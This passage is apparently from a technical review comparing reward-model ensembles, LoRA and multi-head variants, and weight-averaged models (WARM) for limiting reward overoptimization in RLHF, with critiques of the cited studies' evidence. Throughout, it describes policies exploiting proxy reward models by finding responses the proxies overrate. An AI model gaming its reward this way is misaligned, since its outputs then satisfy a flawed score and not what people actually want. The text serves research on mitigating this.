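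Pretraining also gives a larger language model an advantage that a larger random-feature model lacks. In random-feature regression, a larger model has more random features of the same kind, and all the models learn from the same data. A larger language model has learned more from its pretraining text before it sees any comparisons. Having few comparisons limits how well the reward model learns people's preferences, but it doesn't remove that extra knowledge. This fits the fine-tuning results of Wang and colleagues, in which the larger model was more accurate even with the smallest dataset.

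One large model will probably beat an ensemble built from a single checkpoint. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the larger single model beat every ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed. Ensembles have a better chance when their members come from separate pretraining runs, when comparisons are very scarce, or when the developer already uses the largest checkpoint available.

This judgement rests on indirect evidence. None of these studies measured both a and ρ for the same reward models, let alone on responses from an optimized policy. Both could change as the policy moves away from the training data. The members' errors might become more alike because every member extends the same rule about length, or less alike because the data no longer constrains their scores.

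Before committing the whole budget, a developer could roughly compare the options using two small reward models with different seeds, one larger model, and trusted quality ratings for several hundred responses from a partly optimized policy. Suppose a model five times larger has 30% less error variance than a small one. To beat it, averaging five small models would have to reduce error variance by more than 30%, which requires an error correlation below about 0.63. If the two small models' errors are more correlated than that, the larger model is likely to be more accurate than the average of five. The ratings should come from two independent sources where possible, because noise in a single source makes the small models' errors look more alike than they are.

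## Do ensembles with a shared backbone work as well?

An ensemble with a shared backbone takes less compute, but its members still share most of their weights after fine-tuning. This probably makes their errors more alike, which lowers the effective ensemble size. Such an ensemble could still be a good use of compute, because extra heads require so little of it that even a small improvement would justify them.

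### Several heads on one backbone

In a multi-head ensemble, k heads with different random starting weights score the same vector z from the backbone. Each head has its own Bradley-Terry loss, and training reduces the average of these losses. Zhang et al. and Ahmed et al. trained the backbone along with the heads, so gradients from all the heads updated the same backbone weights.

A developer can also freeze the backbone and train only the heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning all of Gemma 2B with a single head, then training ten linear heads on top. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total, and the whole model takes up 9.34 GB on disk, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models.

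Linear heads limit what the ensemble can do. If head i has weights wᵢ, its score is wᵢ · z plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, the mean score is

(1/k) Σ (wᵢ · z) = w̄ · z

where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. The mean of any number of linear heads is therefore the score of one linear head. Extra heads may change how the backbone learns, but averaging their scores afterwards gives nothing that an ordinary reward model of the same size couldn't.

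Disagreement between the heads does add information, though not much when there are few of them. Its variance is

zᵀSz, where S = (1/k) Σ (wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ

With three heads, S has a rank of at most 2. In Gemma 2B, z has 2,048 entries, but the heads' disagreement depends on at most two directions in that space. A policy could change z by any amount in the other directions without making the three heads disagree more. Three full models don't have this restriction, because each one computes its own z.

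Another problem with freezing the backbone is that linear heads trained on the same comparisons become more alike the longer they train. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex for these heads, so with a small penalty on large weights it has exactly one minimum, and every head moves toward it wherever it starts. *RewardUQ* uses small nonlinear networks as heads and adds a penalty that pulls each head toward its own random starting weights.

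*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead adds the output of a random network to each head's score. If this random part is too small, the heads end up alike, and if it is too large, it outweighs what they have learned. Raising the number of heads from 10 to 20 lifted the average best-of-16 result on four image-reasoning benchmarks from 56.05 to 56.50, and going to 100 heads gave only 56.57. On the individual benchmarks, the standard deviation between training seeds was 0.4 to 1.3 points, so even the gain from 10 to 20 heads could be noise.

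Despite these limits, three linear heads did well in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. They used OPT, a family of open language models, with 1.3B parameters for the policy and the proxy reward models and 6.7B for the gold model. A quarter of the preference labels were wrong, as in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments. They ran PPO for 15 epochs, long enough that the gold score rose and then fell with a single reward model. They report that using the minimum score from three heads limited this decline about as well as using the minimum from three full models. They show this in curves averaged over three seeds but give no table of final scores.

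Taking the minimum probably mattered. Unlike the mean, the minimum of several linear heads isn't equivalent to a single linear head, so it can lower the reward for responses that one head scores poorly.

The members of the full ensemble needed their extra epochs of training, because after one epoch the ensemble did not prevent overoptimization. The team suspects that the three-head model needed less training because sharing a backbone helps when the data leave several features equally plausible, but it did not test this.

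Ahmed and colleagues call the savings in time and memory "tremendous" but report no measurements. At 2 bytes per parameter, three full 1.3B models need about 7.8 GB for scoring, and the three-head model needs about 2.6 GB. Coste and colleagues found that four members did noticeably better than three, but Ahmed and colleagues cited them for the claim that four or five bring no gain, and stopped at three. The ensemble of full models in this comparison may therefore have been too small.

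### Making adapters differ

In a LoRA ensemble, the corrections BᵢAᵢ let each member compute its own z. Aᵢ starts with random entries and Bᵢ starts at zero, so the corrections are zero at first and all the members compute the same z. In the first updates, Bᵢ can use only Aᵢx, which consists of a few random combinations of the entries of the layer's input x (16 for a rank-16 adapter). These combinations differ between members, so the members learn different corrections.

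Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random starting values alone did not give useful uncertainty estimates. They suspect the ensemble members stay too similar because each learns only a small change to the same weights.

To address this, they add a diversity term to the training loss. For each adapted layer, they stack the members' A matrices into one matrix. The stack has the same rank as a single member's A if all the members have the same A, and k times that rank if all the rows are linearly independent. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they instead increase the ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For five rank-16 adapters whose rows all have the same length, this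 ratio is 4 if the members are identical and each has perpendicular rows, and about 8.9 if all 80 rows are perpendicular.

This may not measure the right kind of diversity, for two reasons. Random rows with 4,096 entries are nearly perpendicular, so the ratio is close to its maximum before training begins. The term also doesn't depend on the B matrices or the scores, so two members can have very different A matrices and still overrate the same responses.

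The rest of the loss has a related weakness. Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the mean of the members' scores, so no member has to predict the preferences well by itself. If one member's score were too high and another's too low by the same amount, this part of the loss wouldn't change, and their disagreement wouldn't indicate a lack of data.

Members can also learn from different data. The mildest way to do this is to shuffle the same comparisons into a different order for each member. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) give each training example a whole-number weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. On average, a member's training leaves out 37% of the examples and counts 26% of them more than once.

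*POETS* applies this to an ensemble of policies, with LoRA adapters only in the last layer. Sixteen members take 7.7% more running time and 16.8% more memory than one policy. A reward model couldn't get the same benefit from this design, because its last layer outputs a single number and adapters there would just be extra linear heads. On molecular design tasks, the members' disagreement closely tracked their squared error, which is better than the arguments above suggest. However, those members kept receiving true scores for newly generated molecules, while an ordinary reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

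*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each ensemble member a separate part of the data. The researchers train several LoRA policies with a variant of DPO, then favour responses to which every member gives a reasonably high probability. Each comparison trains only one member, so fine-tuning the whole ensemble takes about as much compute as fine-tuning one adapter on all the data. The disadvantage is that each member gets less data. Five members sharing 100,000 comparisons get only 20,000 each. Based on their theory, the researchers therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that is still reliably pessimistic.

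None of these methods directly measures or controls the correlation between the members' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that using different seeds, or even different models, doesn't guarantee that the members will make different errors on the responses an optimized policy produces.

### Adapters against heads and full models

Zhang and colleagues tested all three kinds of ensemble, with three members in each. Both the policy and the reward models started from a 7B Llama model trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. The ensembles consistently had higher win rates than a single reward model. The full and LoRA ensembles did best in best-of-n with n between 50 and 200, and the LoRA ensemble did best in PPO. The team reports these win rates only as curves.

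It does give MT-Bench scores for the policies with the most PPO training. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, and a language model scores the answers out of 10.

| Ensemble | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

If the margins are standard errors, the LoRA ensemble's lead over the linear heads is about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The first row is also puzzling, because the team says elsewhere that it could not run the full ensemble in PPO. The table therefore isn't good evidence that adapters match or beat full models under reinforcement learning.

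The LoRA ensemble's two-stage training also complicates the comparison. The first stage trained the backbone on a noisy preference dataset, and the second trained the adapters on human preferences. The other ensembles used both datasets without this division. Finishing on the human data may have helped the LoRA ensemble regardless of how diverse its members were.

In best-of-n, the linear heads did worse than the full ensemble, which seems to conflict with Ahmed and colleagues' result. The scoring rule could explain the difference. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores, which reduces a set of linear heads to a single head, while Ahmed and colleagues used the minimum.

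### Is the mean enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tried a lower confidence bound, which is like the variance penalty but subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. They tested it with several multipliers on the linear-head and LoRA ensembles and found no significant difference from the plain mean.

Zhai and colleagues found the opposite in PPO. They trained a 1.3B policy to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model was an ensemble of five adapters on a 350M backbone, and a 6B gold model had labelled the comparisons. When the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score, the gold score fell substantially after its peak, even with the diversity term. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean eliminated the decline. The policy trained with this penalty scored lower with the reward model and higher with the gold model.

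The amount of optimization is a likely reason for the disagreement. Best-of-200 corresponds to a KL distance of at most 4.3 nats, while Zhai and colleagues trained their policies to around 100 nats. These distances aren't comparable across methods, but the summarization policies clearly passed the point where the gold score declined. Coste and colleagues also found that the combining rule mattered little for best-of-n win rates and much more in PPO. A developer who plans only mild best-of-n sampling can probably use the mean, but would then have little reason to use an ensemble of linear heads.

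The same summarization experiments provide some evidence that the diversity term helps. Disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly over the first 50 nats and then hardly distinguished good summaries from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, disagreement rose more gradually throughout training, so it was a better guide to how far the policy had moved.

Adapter ensembles improved accuracy on held-out comparisons more with the larger backbone. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for an ensemble of five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for an ensemble of five diverse ones. With the 350M model, the corresponding figures were 69.4%, 69.7% and 69.7%.

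The team also reports slightly better calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities are closer to how often the predictions are right. But all its calibration errors are strangely high, between 0.48 and 0.52. A model that always predicted 50% and ranked 70% of pairs correctly would have an error of only 0.2. The team rescaled the score differences before calculating the errors, and either the rescaling or the way it grouped the predictions may have inflated them. The small differences between methods therefore mean little.

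Zhai and colleagues' complete method does clearly better than ordinary RLHF with one fully fine-tuned reward model, on both summaries and question answering. The two methods differ in the reward model, the uncertainty penalty and the form of the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapters. The gold model for question answering had 3B parameters, fewer than the 7B model whose answers it scored, although it had trained on more preference data. The team warns that their penalty can be too cautious and discourage good responses as well as bad ones.

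### Measuring uncertainty without training a policy

If disagreement is the main thing that a shared-backbone ensemble adds, a developer should ask how good that signal is and whether an ensemble is needed to get it. *RewardUQ* compares four ways to produce a score r and an uncertainty estimate u:

- **Multi-head ensemble.** Twenty small two-layer networks score the vector z from a frozen backbone, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
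- **LoRA ensemble.** Eight rank-16 adapters each have their own linear head, and u is again the standard deviation.
- **Dropout.** A model trained with DPO supplies the implicit reward. Randomly switching off parts of its final vector in 20 different ways gives 20 scores, and u is their standard deviation.
- **Bayesian linear head.** One linear head scores the vector from a frozen backbone, and u comes from a formula.

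The formula in the last method is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, and λI adds a small constant along every direction. The result is small in directions where the training pairs often differed and large where they rarely did. It has the same form as the variance of several linear heads, but it needs only one head and covers every direction in z instead of at most k − 1.

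The team trained these methods on three preference datasets with roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The backbones were Qwen 3 models with 0.6B to 32B parameters. The team used LoRA and dropout only with backbones up to 4B because these two methods need more compute.

Each method gives a response an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a fixed multiplier. A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. Let T and F be the shares of pairs that the method ranks correctly and incorrectly, and let CT and CF be the shares that it ranks correctly with confidence and incorrectly with confidence. The ranking score is

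CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose one model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with 50% confidently right and 5% confidently wrong. Its ranking score is 0.46. A second model ranks 85% correctly, with 60% confidently right and 9% confidently wrong, and its score is 0.40. The more accurate model scores lower because it makes more confident mistakes.

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration in two ways, by the usual calibration error of the predicted probabilities and by how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. In a detailed comparison at 0.6B and 4B, all four methods did similarly well, with errors below 0.1 on the first measure and below 0.01 on the second. There were exceptions elsewhere. For example, the multi-head ensemble's bounds were much less reliable on the 32B Qwen 3 model.

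The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the multi-head ensemble on one of the three datasets. This weakens the case for multi-head ensembles in particular, because a single head with a formula for its uncertainty often did better than 20 heads.

The two methods with frozen backbones did worse than LoRA and dropout when they started from ordinary Qwen 3 models, but improved greatly when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. That is roughly 420 times as many as in the smallest of the three datasets, so much of the benefit may come from the additional data. All the heads also inherit any errors the starting model learned from those comparisons.

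Larger backbones brought diminishing returns on the ranking score. The team attributes this to overconfidence in the larger models, although its calibration plots show that the smaller models were also slightly overconfident in their confident predictions. Accuracy generally kept improving with size or levelled off, and a developer who uses only the score r doesn't need the intervals that lowered the larger models' ranking, so the result isn't good evidence against larger reward models.

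*RewardUQ* did not train or sample from any policy. The team chose this scope to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the variability of PPO and DPO training. Its rankings may not hold under heavy optimization, because a policy could find responses with overly high scores and low estimated uncertainty.

### How strong is the evidence?

Some studies test a shared backbone against full models more directly than others. The table lists the number of runs per method and the strongest optimization in each.

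| Study | Includes a full ensemble | Runs per method | Strongest optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | 3 | 15 epochs of PPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in best-of-n | 10 in best-of-n, 5 in PPO | Best-of-200 and PPO |
| Zhai and colleagues | No | 4 on summaries | PPO to around 100 nats |
| *RewardUQ* | No | No repeats reported | None |

Only the first two can support a claim that a shared backbone works as well as separate models. Three runs are too few to show that two methods are equal. If the standard deviation between runs is s, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±2.3s with three runs each, compared with ±0.9s with ten. With three runs, the methods could therefore differ substantially even if their curves look similar.

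The best-supported claim is that three adapters do about as well as three full models under mild best-of-n sampling. Using three heads in place of three full models in long PPO runs is promising but needs testing on more seeds. No experiment here combines many runs, heavy optimization and a full ensemble.

None of the policy experiments included a larger single reward model that used as much compute as the ensemble. This matters little for multi-head ensembles, because the three-head model and the single model that Ahmed and colleagues compared already use nearly the same compute. On that evidence, a developer who is training a reward model anyway could reasonably add a few heads and use the minimum of their scores.

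A LoRA ensemble needs to be compared with a larger single model, because each adapter requires its own pass through the backbone. Scoring with Zhang and colleagues' three adapters on a 7B backbone takes about as much compute as scoring with one 21B model. The original Llama family included a 13B model, which would have used less compute than the three adapters, but they did not try it as a reward model.

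The omission is even clearer in the summarization experiments of Zhai and colleagues. Five passes through their 350M backbone take about as much compute as one pass through a 1.75B model. Their policy was a 1.3B model from the same family, so they could have fine-tuned that model as a single reward model and used less compute for scoring. Until someone tests this, the clearest advantage of a LoRA ensemble over a larger model is that it needs less memory.

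## Can averaging weights replace averaging scores?

Averaging the weights of several reward models into one model avoids the extra scoring passes that a LoRA ensemble needs. This is worthwhile if the merged model guides a policy about as well as the ensemble.

### How WARM works

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced this method. The title stands for "weight averaged reward models". With M members whose parameters are φ₁, …, φ_M, the merged model has parameters

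φ̄ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

All the members start from the same pretrained language model and the same output layer. The team trained that layer first, with the rest of the network frozen, because a random output layer would have distorted the network's features early in fine-tuning and pushed the members' weights further apart.

The members also have to differ, or averaging them would achieve nothing. Each was trained on the comparisons in a different order, with one of three learning rates and one of two dropout rates. They also started from three different versions of the language model, which the team saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of the preceding stage, in which the model was trained to imitate good summaries.

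These runs resemble an ordinary search for good training settings. A developer who does such a search already has the member models and usually discards all but one.

### Linear mode connectivity

It is surprising that averaging the weights of two neural networks works at all, because networks that give identical scores can arrange their hidden units differently. One network might detect length with its first hidden unit and politeness with its second, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would make each unit a blend of two unrelated detectors.

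Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange the units. Their weights are then linearly connected, which means that the models on the straight line between them also work well. Ramé and colleagues define this property, called linear mode connectivity, by accuracy. For any λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂)

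If two reward models are 75% and 77% accurate, averaging their weights should give a model that is at least 76% accurate. According to earlier work that the team cites, networks trained from scratch don't have this property, even if they start from the same random weights.

The team found that the property held for the pairs of reward models they tested. Averaging two models from separate runs helped more than averaging two checkpoints from one run, because the checkpoints were too alike. All the accuracies in this test lay between 75.8% and 76.5%, so the gains were small in every case.

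### Why averaged weights resemble averaged scores

If the members' weights are close together, a Taylor expansion shows that the merged model's score is close to the mean of the members' scores. Let r(φ) be the score that a model with parameters φ gives to some response, and expand each member's score around φ̄. The first-order terms are proportional to φᵢ − φ̄, and these differences add up to zero. This leaves

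(1/M) Σ r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + (1/2M) Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)ᵀ H (φᵢ − φ̄)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of r at φ̄. Halving every member's distance from φ̄ cuts the gap between the two scores to about a quarter.

In the tests on pairs, the merged model had nearly the same accuracy as the averaged scores. But members that are very close together make similar errors, so averaging their weights or their scores helps little. The developer needs members that are far enough apart for averaging to help but close enough to merge.

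### Features that only some members learn

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights can be better than averaging scores when some of the labels are wrong. Their argument uses a simplified two-layer network. The first layer either extracts a feature of the response or misses it, and the second layer gives weight only to the extracted features.

Suppose five members have all learned to reward summaries for covering the main point of a post. One has also memorized some mislabelled examples and now rewards a stock phrase. That member has a value of 1 for the phrase in both layers, and the other four have 0.

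Averaging the five scores gives the phrase a weight of 1/5, or 0.2. Averaging the parameters gives it a weight of 0.2 in each of the two layers. The score multiplies the layers together, so the phrase's final weight is 0.04. Covering the main point keeps a weight of 1 under both methods.

Now compare two summaries, where the phrase is very prominent in the second:

| Summary | Covers the main point | Strength of the phrase | Mean of five scores | Score of the merged model |
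|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| B | 0 | 6 | **1.2** | 0.24 |

Averaging the scores selects B because one member gave it a 6, while the merged model selects A. Taking the minimum of the five scores would also select A, so a conservative ensemble could avoid this mistake too, but it would need five times as much scoring compute as the merged model.

In general, if a fraction p of the members has learned a feature, averaging scores scales its contribution by p and averaging weights scales it by p². This applies equally to good and bad features. Suppose 90% of members reward length and only 30% have learned to detect a certain kind of factual error. Averaging scores then favours length by three to one, and averaging weights favours it by nine to one. A merged model could therefore be worse than the ensemble at detecting subtle errors.

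The team extends the rule to p^L for a network with L layers, but this can't be taken literally for a real language model. With 32 layers, a feature that 90% of members had learned would keep only about 3% of its weight, and the merged model would behave very differently from the ensemble. In the accuracy tests, the two performed nearly the same. Fine-tuned models probably avoid this loss because most of their features already exist in the shared checkpoint.

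The argument also depends on members that differ noticeably. The drop from 0.2 to 0.04 is a second-order effect, which the Taylor expansion neglects for nearby members. If the members are close enough for that approximation to be very accurate, the merged model saves compute but adds little protection against wrong labels.

To test the argument, the team trained reward models with 25% of the labels swapped. The merged model matched the wrong training labels less often than the averaged scores did, by up to about 6 percentage points for some pairs of members. It was also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels, but more accurate on summaries from new policies, by at most about 2 points.

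This supports the claim that merging reduces memorization. However, the swapped labels were random, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so each member memorized them differently. Human labelers' consistent tastes would give p close to 1, and neither merging nor averaging scores removes them.

### Tests on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used the Reddit summarization task, with labels from an AI judge instead of people. The judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2 language model, prompted to reason about each pair of summaries before choosing and given each pair in both orders. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, the smallest size in the experiments. A separate reward model one size up, PaLM-XS, supplied a "control" score that tracked true quality.

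The team trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from a varied set of policies. Every average of M models uses the M most accurate of the ten. This selection helped, but a developer who copies the method needs all ten fine-tuning runs and a labelled test set for the ranking.

For best-of-n, a PaLM policy generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 prompts, and a T5 policy generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 prompts. Merging two reward models gave higher control scores than either model alone, and merging six raised the scores further. With the T5 policy, the AI judge preferred the summaries selected by the merged models over randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time.

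The team trained a PaLM-XS policy with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The control score rose and then collapsed with every reward model. Merging more models generally raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but going from six to ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the last four models were the least accurate.

In the paper's headline result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against six merged reward models beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The AI judge that picked the winners had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the win rate can't show whether a policy exploits the judge's weaknesses.

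Both policies also used the same KL penalty. The team found that the best penalty is weaker for a merged model than for a single one, so one setting can't be ideal for both.

### How did it compare with a score ensemble?

Ramé and colleagues tested score ensembles with only two members, because of the compute required. The like-for-like comparisons are therefore between two merged models and the mean score of two models:

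| Test | Training labels | Merged model compared with mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new policies' summaries | Clean | Nearly equal |
| Accuracy on new policies' summaries | 25% wrong | Up to about 2 points higher |
| Best-of-8, PaLM policy | Clean, and 25% wrong | Higher control score |
| Best-of-1,000, T5 policy | Clean, and 25% wrong | Higher control score |
| Best-of-n, T5 policy | From the control model | Higher control score |
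| Reinforcement learning | Clean, and 25% wrong | Higher control score |

The merged model did at least as well as the two-member ensemble every time, with half the scoring compute. In reinforcement learning with clean labels, the ensemble led to an early collapse and a clearly lower control score.

This is good evidence that merging two models is at least as useful as averaging two scores. It doesn't show how merging compares with a stronger ensemble, because the six merged models were never compared with six averaged scores, with or without a penalty for disagreement. That comparison matters because Coste and colleagues saw benefits up to four members, and in PPO their gains came mainly from the penalty rather than the mean.

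The size of the gap between the policies after reinforcement learning is also hard to explain, since the two methods had nearly the same accuracy. The difference between the methods may grow as the policy moves away from the training data, which would fit the results with wrong labels. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the team doesn't report repeating the training runs with different seeds.

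### Would one larger model have done better?

The team did not train a policy against a larger reward model, but the accuracy of the control model, which is one size larger, suggests how one might compare. It was 80.1% accurate on the 92,000 test pairs, while averages of up to ten PaLM-XXS models were between 75.2% and 76.8% accurate, whichever models were included. Moving up one size therefore improved on the best average by at least 3.3 points, while the best average improved on the worst single model by at most 1.6 points.

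A PaLM-XS reward model would have been practical, since the policy and the value model were already that size. But the paper doesn't give parameter counts, so it's impossible to calculate how many small models would use the same compute as one larger model. The control model was also pretrained separately, which may account for some of its lead. Test accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be.

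Eisenstein and colleagues' results also suggest that a larger single model would beat a merged one. In all eight of their tests, a larger single model beat an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained checkpoint, which is the kind of ensemble a merged model approximates. The merged model could beat the larger one only if averaging weights had some advantage over averaging scores.

If scoring compute is the constraint, however, a merged model should be compared with a single model of the same size, and the merged models did better in every such comparison. This makes merging most attractive when best-of-n sampling is used heavily.

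### What merging gives up

Merged models must share an architecture and a pretrained checkpoint, which rules out combining models from different companies or with different pretraining seeds. Different pretraining seeds provide the most useful kind of diversity, since they make ensembles more robust under optimization, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also notes.

A developer could avoid this problem by averaging the weights of reward models that share a pretraining run, then averaging scores across runs. Neither team tested this, but with Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models of each size, it would reduce 25 scoring passes to five and keep the pretraining diversity.

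A merged model also gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalize. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that simply averaging scores often works about as well as more cautious rules. Their argument is reasonable for mild best-of-n sampling but less convincing for long reinforcement learning runs, where penalizing disagreement mattered much more. Keeping the separate members just to measure disagreement would bring back the scoring compute that merging saves.

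Weight averaging also doesn't remove errors that every member shares. In an example from Ramé and colleagues, all the members rely mainly on a summary's length, so the merged model probably will too.

### An independent test

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared merged models with score ensembles while repeating the whole RLHF process four times. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on them, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. A 7B gold model labelled the comparisons. The policy was a 410M Pythia model, and the main proxy reward models were based on Pythia 70M.

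By the fourth round, the team had four reward models. They tried using the newest one alone, taking the mean or the minimum of all the models' scores, and averaging the models' weights. Most results cover eight random seeds, more than is usual in this field.

The method of combining the models made little difference, and all methods performed similarly up to a KL distance of about 50 nats. The mean score was not significantly better than the newest model alone. Merged models and averaged scores differed significantly only at intermediate distances, and the team doesn't say in its discussion which performed better there.

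Wolf and colleagues conclude that the choice between these methods should depend on compute. This criterion favours merging over a score ensemble, but it equally favours using the newest model alone.

The experiment isn't a replication of *WARM*, because each member learned from a different policy's answers, while Ramé and colleagues trained every member on the same comparisons. The output layers also started from random values instead of a shared, already trained layer, which may have made the models harder to merge. The result still shows that merging weights doesn't always beat averaging scores.

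A single reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than any way of combining the four models, including merging their weights. The single model was the same size as the merged one and used the same data. Fine-tuning compute was also equal if the number of passes was the same, because training one model on four rounds of data takes as much compute as training four models on one round each. The full procedure used more compute because the team retrained on the growing dataset in every round.

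New comparisons mattered more than either choice. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive however the data were combined. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

The team also tried reward models based on Pythia 160M, which did consistently better. Taking the mean or minimum of several scores benefited most from the larger size, and by the fourth round both came close to the single model trained on all the data. The team doesn't discuss how well merging worked at this size.

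These sizes allow a comparison at nearly equal compute. Pythia 160M has about 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary matrices and Pythia 70M has about 19 million, so one larger reward model takes about 12% more scoring compute than four smaller ones. Wolf and colleagues compare each method with itself at the two sizes and show the gold scores only as curves. A direct comparison of one 160M model with four 70M models would be easy to run in the same set-up.

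### Merged reward models in Llama 3 and Gemma 3

Two large developers have used averaged reward models in released systems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta averaged models from runs with different data or settings at several stages of training, including reward modelling. It does not compare the averaged reward model with an unaveraged one at that point, although it reports careful tests of other choices, such as how much long-context data to include.

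Meta used the reward model mainly to choose among sampled responses, then fine-tuned the policy on the chosen ones. It trained on preferences with DPO, so the averaged reward model was not used in the long reinforcement learning runs where overoptimization is worst.

Gemma 3 is a closer match to the experiments in *WARM*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with an improved version of WARM, using weight averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The policy also received rewards for code that ran correctly and for correct math answers, which are much harder to exploit than reward model scores. The report's ablations cover architecture and image handling, so they don't show how much the averaged reward models contributed.

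Google DeepMind also developed WARM, so its use of WARM in Gemma 3 isn't independent confirmation. Both companies presumably found that averaging did no harm, but merging several models that are already fine-tuned takes almost no compute, so even a very small benefit would justify it.

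## Were the single-model baselines strong enough?

Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from comparisons with one ordinary reward model. Developers can get better results from a single model by choosing the KL penalty well, keeping the best of several training runs, or using a better training method. Some of these options need little more compute than the ordinary model, and some have beaten ensembles.

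### Tuning the KL penalty

In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining, compared with 0.01 for conservative ensembles, and scored lower as a result. But that gap comes from choosing the penalty to prevent any decline. The penalty that gave a single model the highest final score was also 0.01, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels wrong.

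In its main PPO comparison, which used 44M reward models, the team gave each method its best penalty. The variance-penalized ensemble won on at least 60% of prompts, whether the labels were clean or noisy. At every penalty tried, the conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single model, and their lead was largest at small penalties. So a badly chosen penalty doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage in this set-up.

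It is unclear whether that holds elsewhere. The team names penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and a single model might do best somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1. The comparison across penalties used one PPO seed per reward model, one policy and one synthetic gold model. The team also scored policies after a fixed number of steps, so a single model that had passed its peak scored lower than it would have with early stopping.

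The same penalty is also somewhat stronger for an ensemble than for a single model, because averaging narrows the spread of the scores, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. With five independent members, the spread shrinks by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. With correlated members, it shrinks by less. This can explain only a small part of a twentyfold gap.

### Picking the best member

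Averaging the single-model results over the ensemble's five members can hide a good model. With clean labels, one of the five 44M models did not overoptimize in best-of-n. It also had the highest validation loss, so a developer who kept the model with the lowest loss would have discarded it. One case doesn't show that validation loss is misleading in general, since a robust model would have the highest loss of the five by chance one time in five. But it is consistent with what Rafailov and colleagues found, that held-out accuracy was a poor guide to the resulting policy.

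Coste and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's win rates against its five members. We can use these to bound how much picking the right member could have reduced the ensemble's advantage, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. The table applies this bound to the variance-penalized ensemble.

| Reward models | Best-of-n, average | Best-of-n, lowest possible | PPO, average | PPO, lowest possible |
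|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, clean labels | 57.2% | 55.4% | 60.2% | 53.4% |
| 7M, noisy labels | 61.3% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 51.6% |
| 44M, noisy labels | 58.2% | 56.2% | 63.0% | 56.8% |
| 1.3B, noisy labels | 73.8% | 72.2% | 63.1% | 56.7% |

The ensemble therefore beat each of its members on most prompts, including the member that didn't overoptimize. But in PPO with 7M models, the plain mean's win rates were spread so widely around 50.8% that at least one must have been below 50%, so at least one single model did better than the mean of all five.

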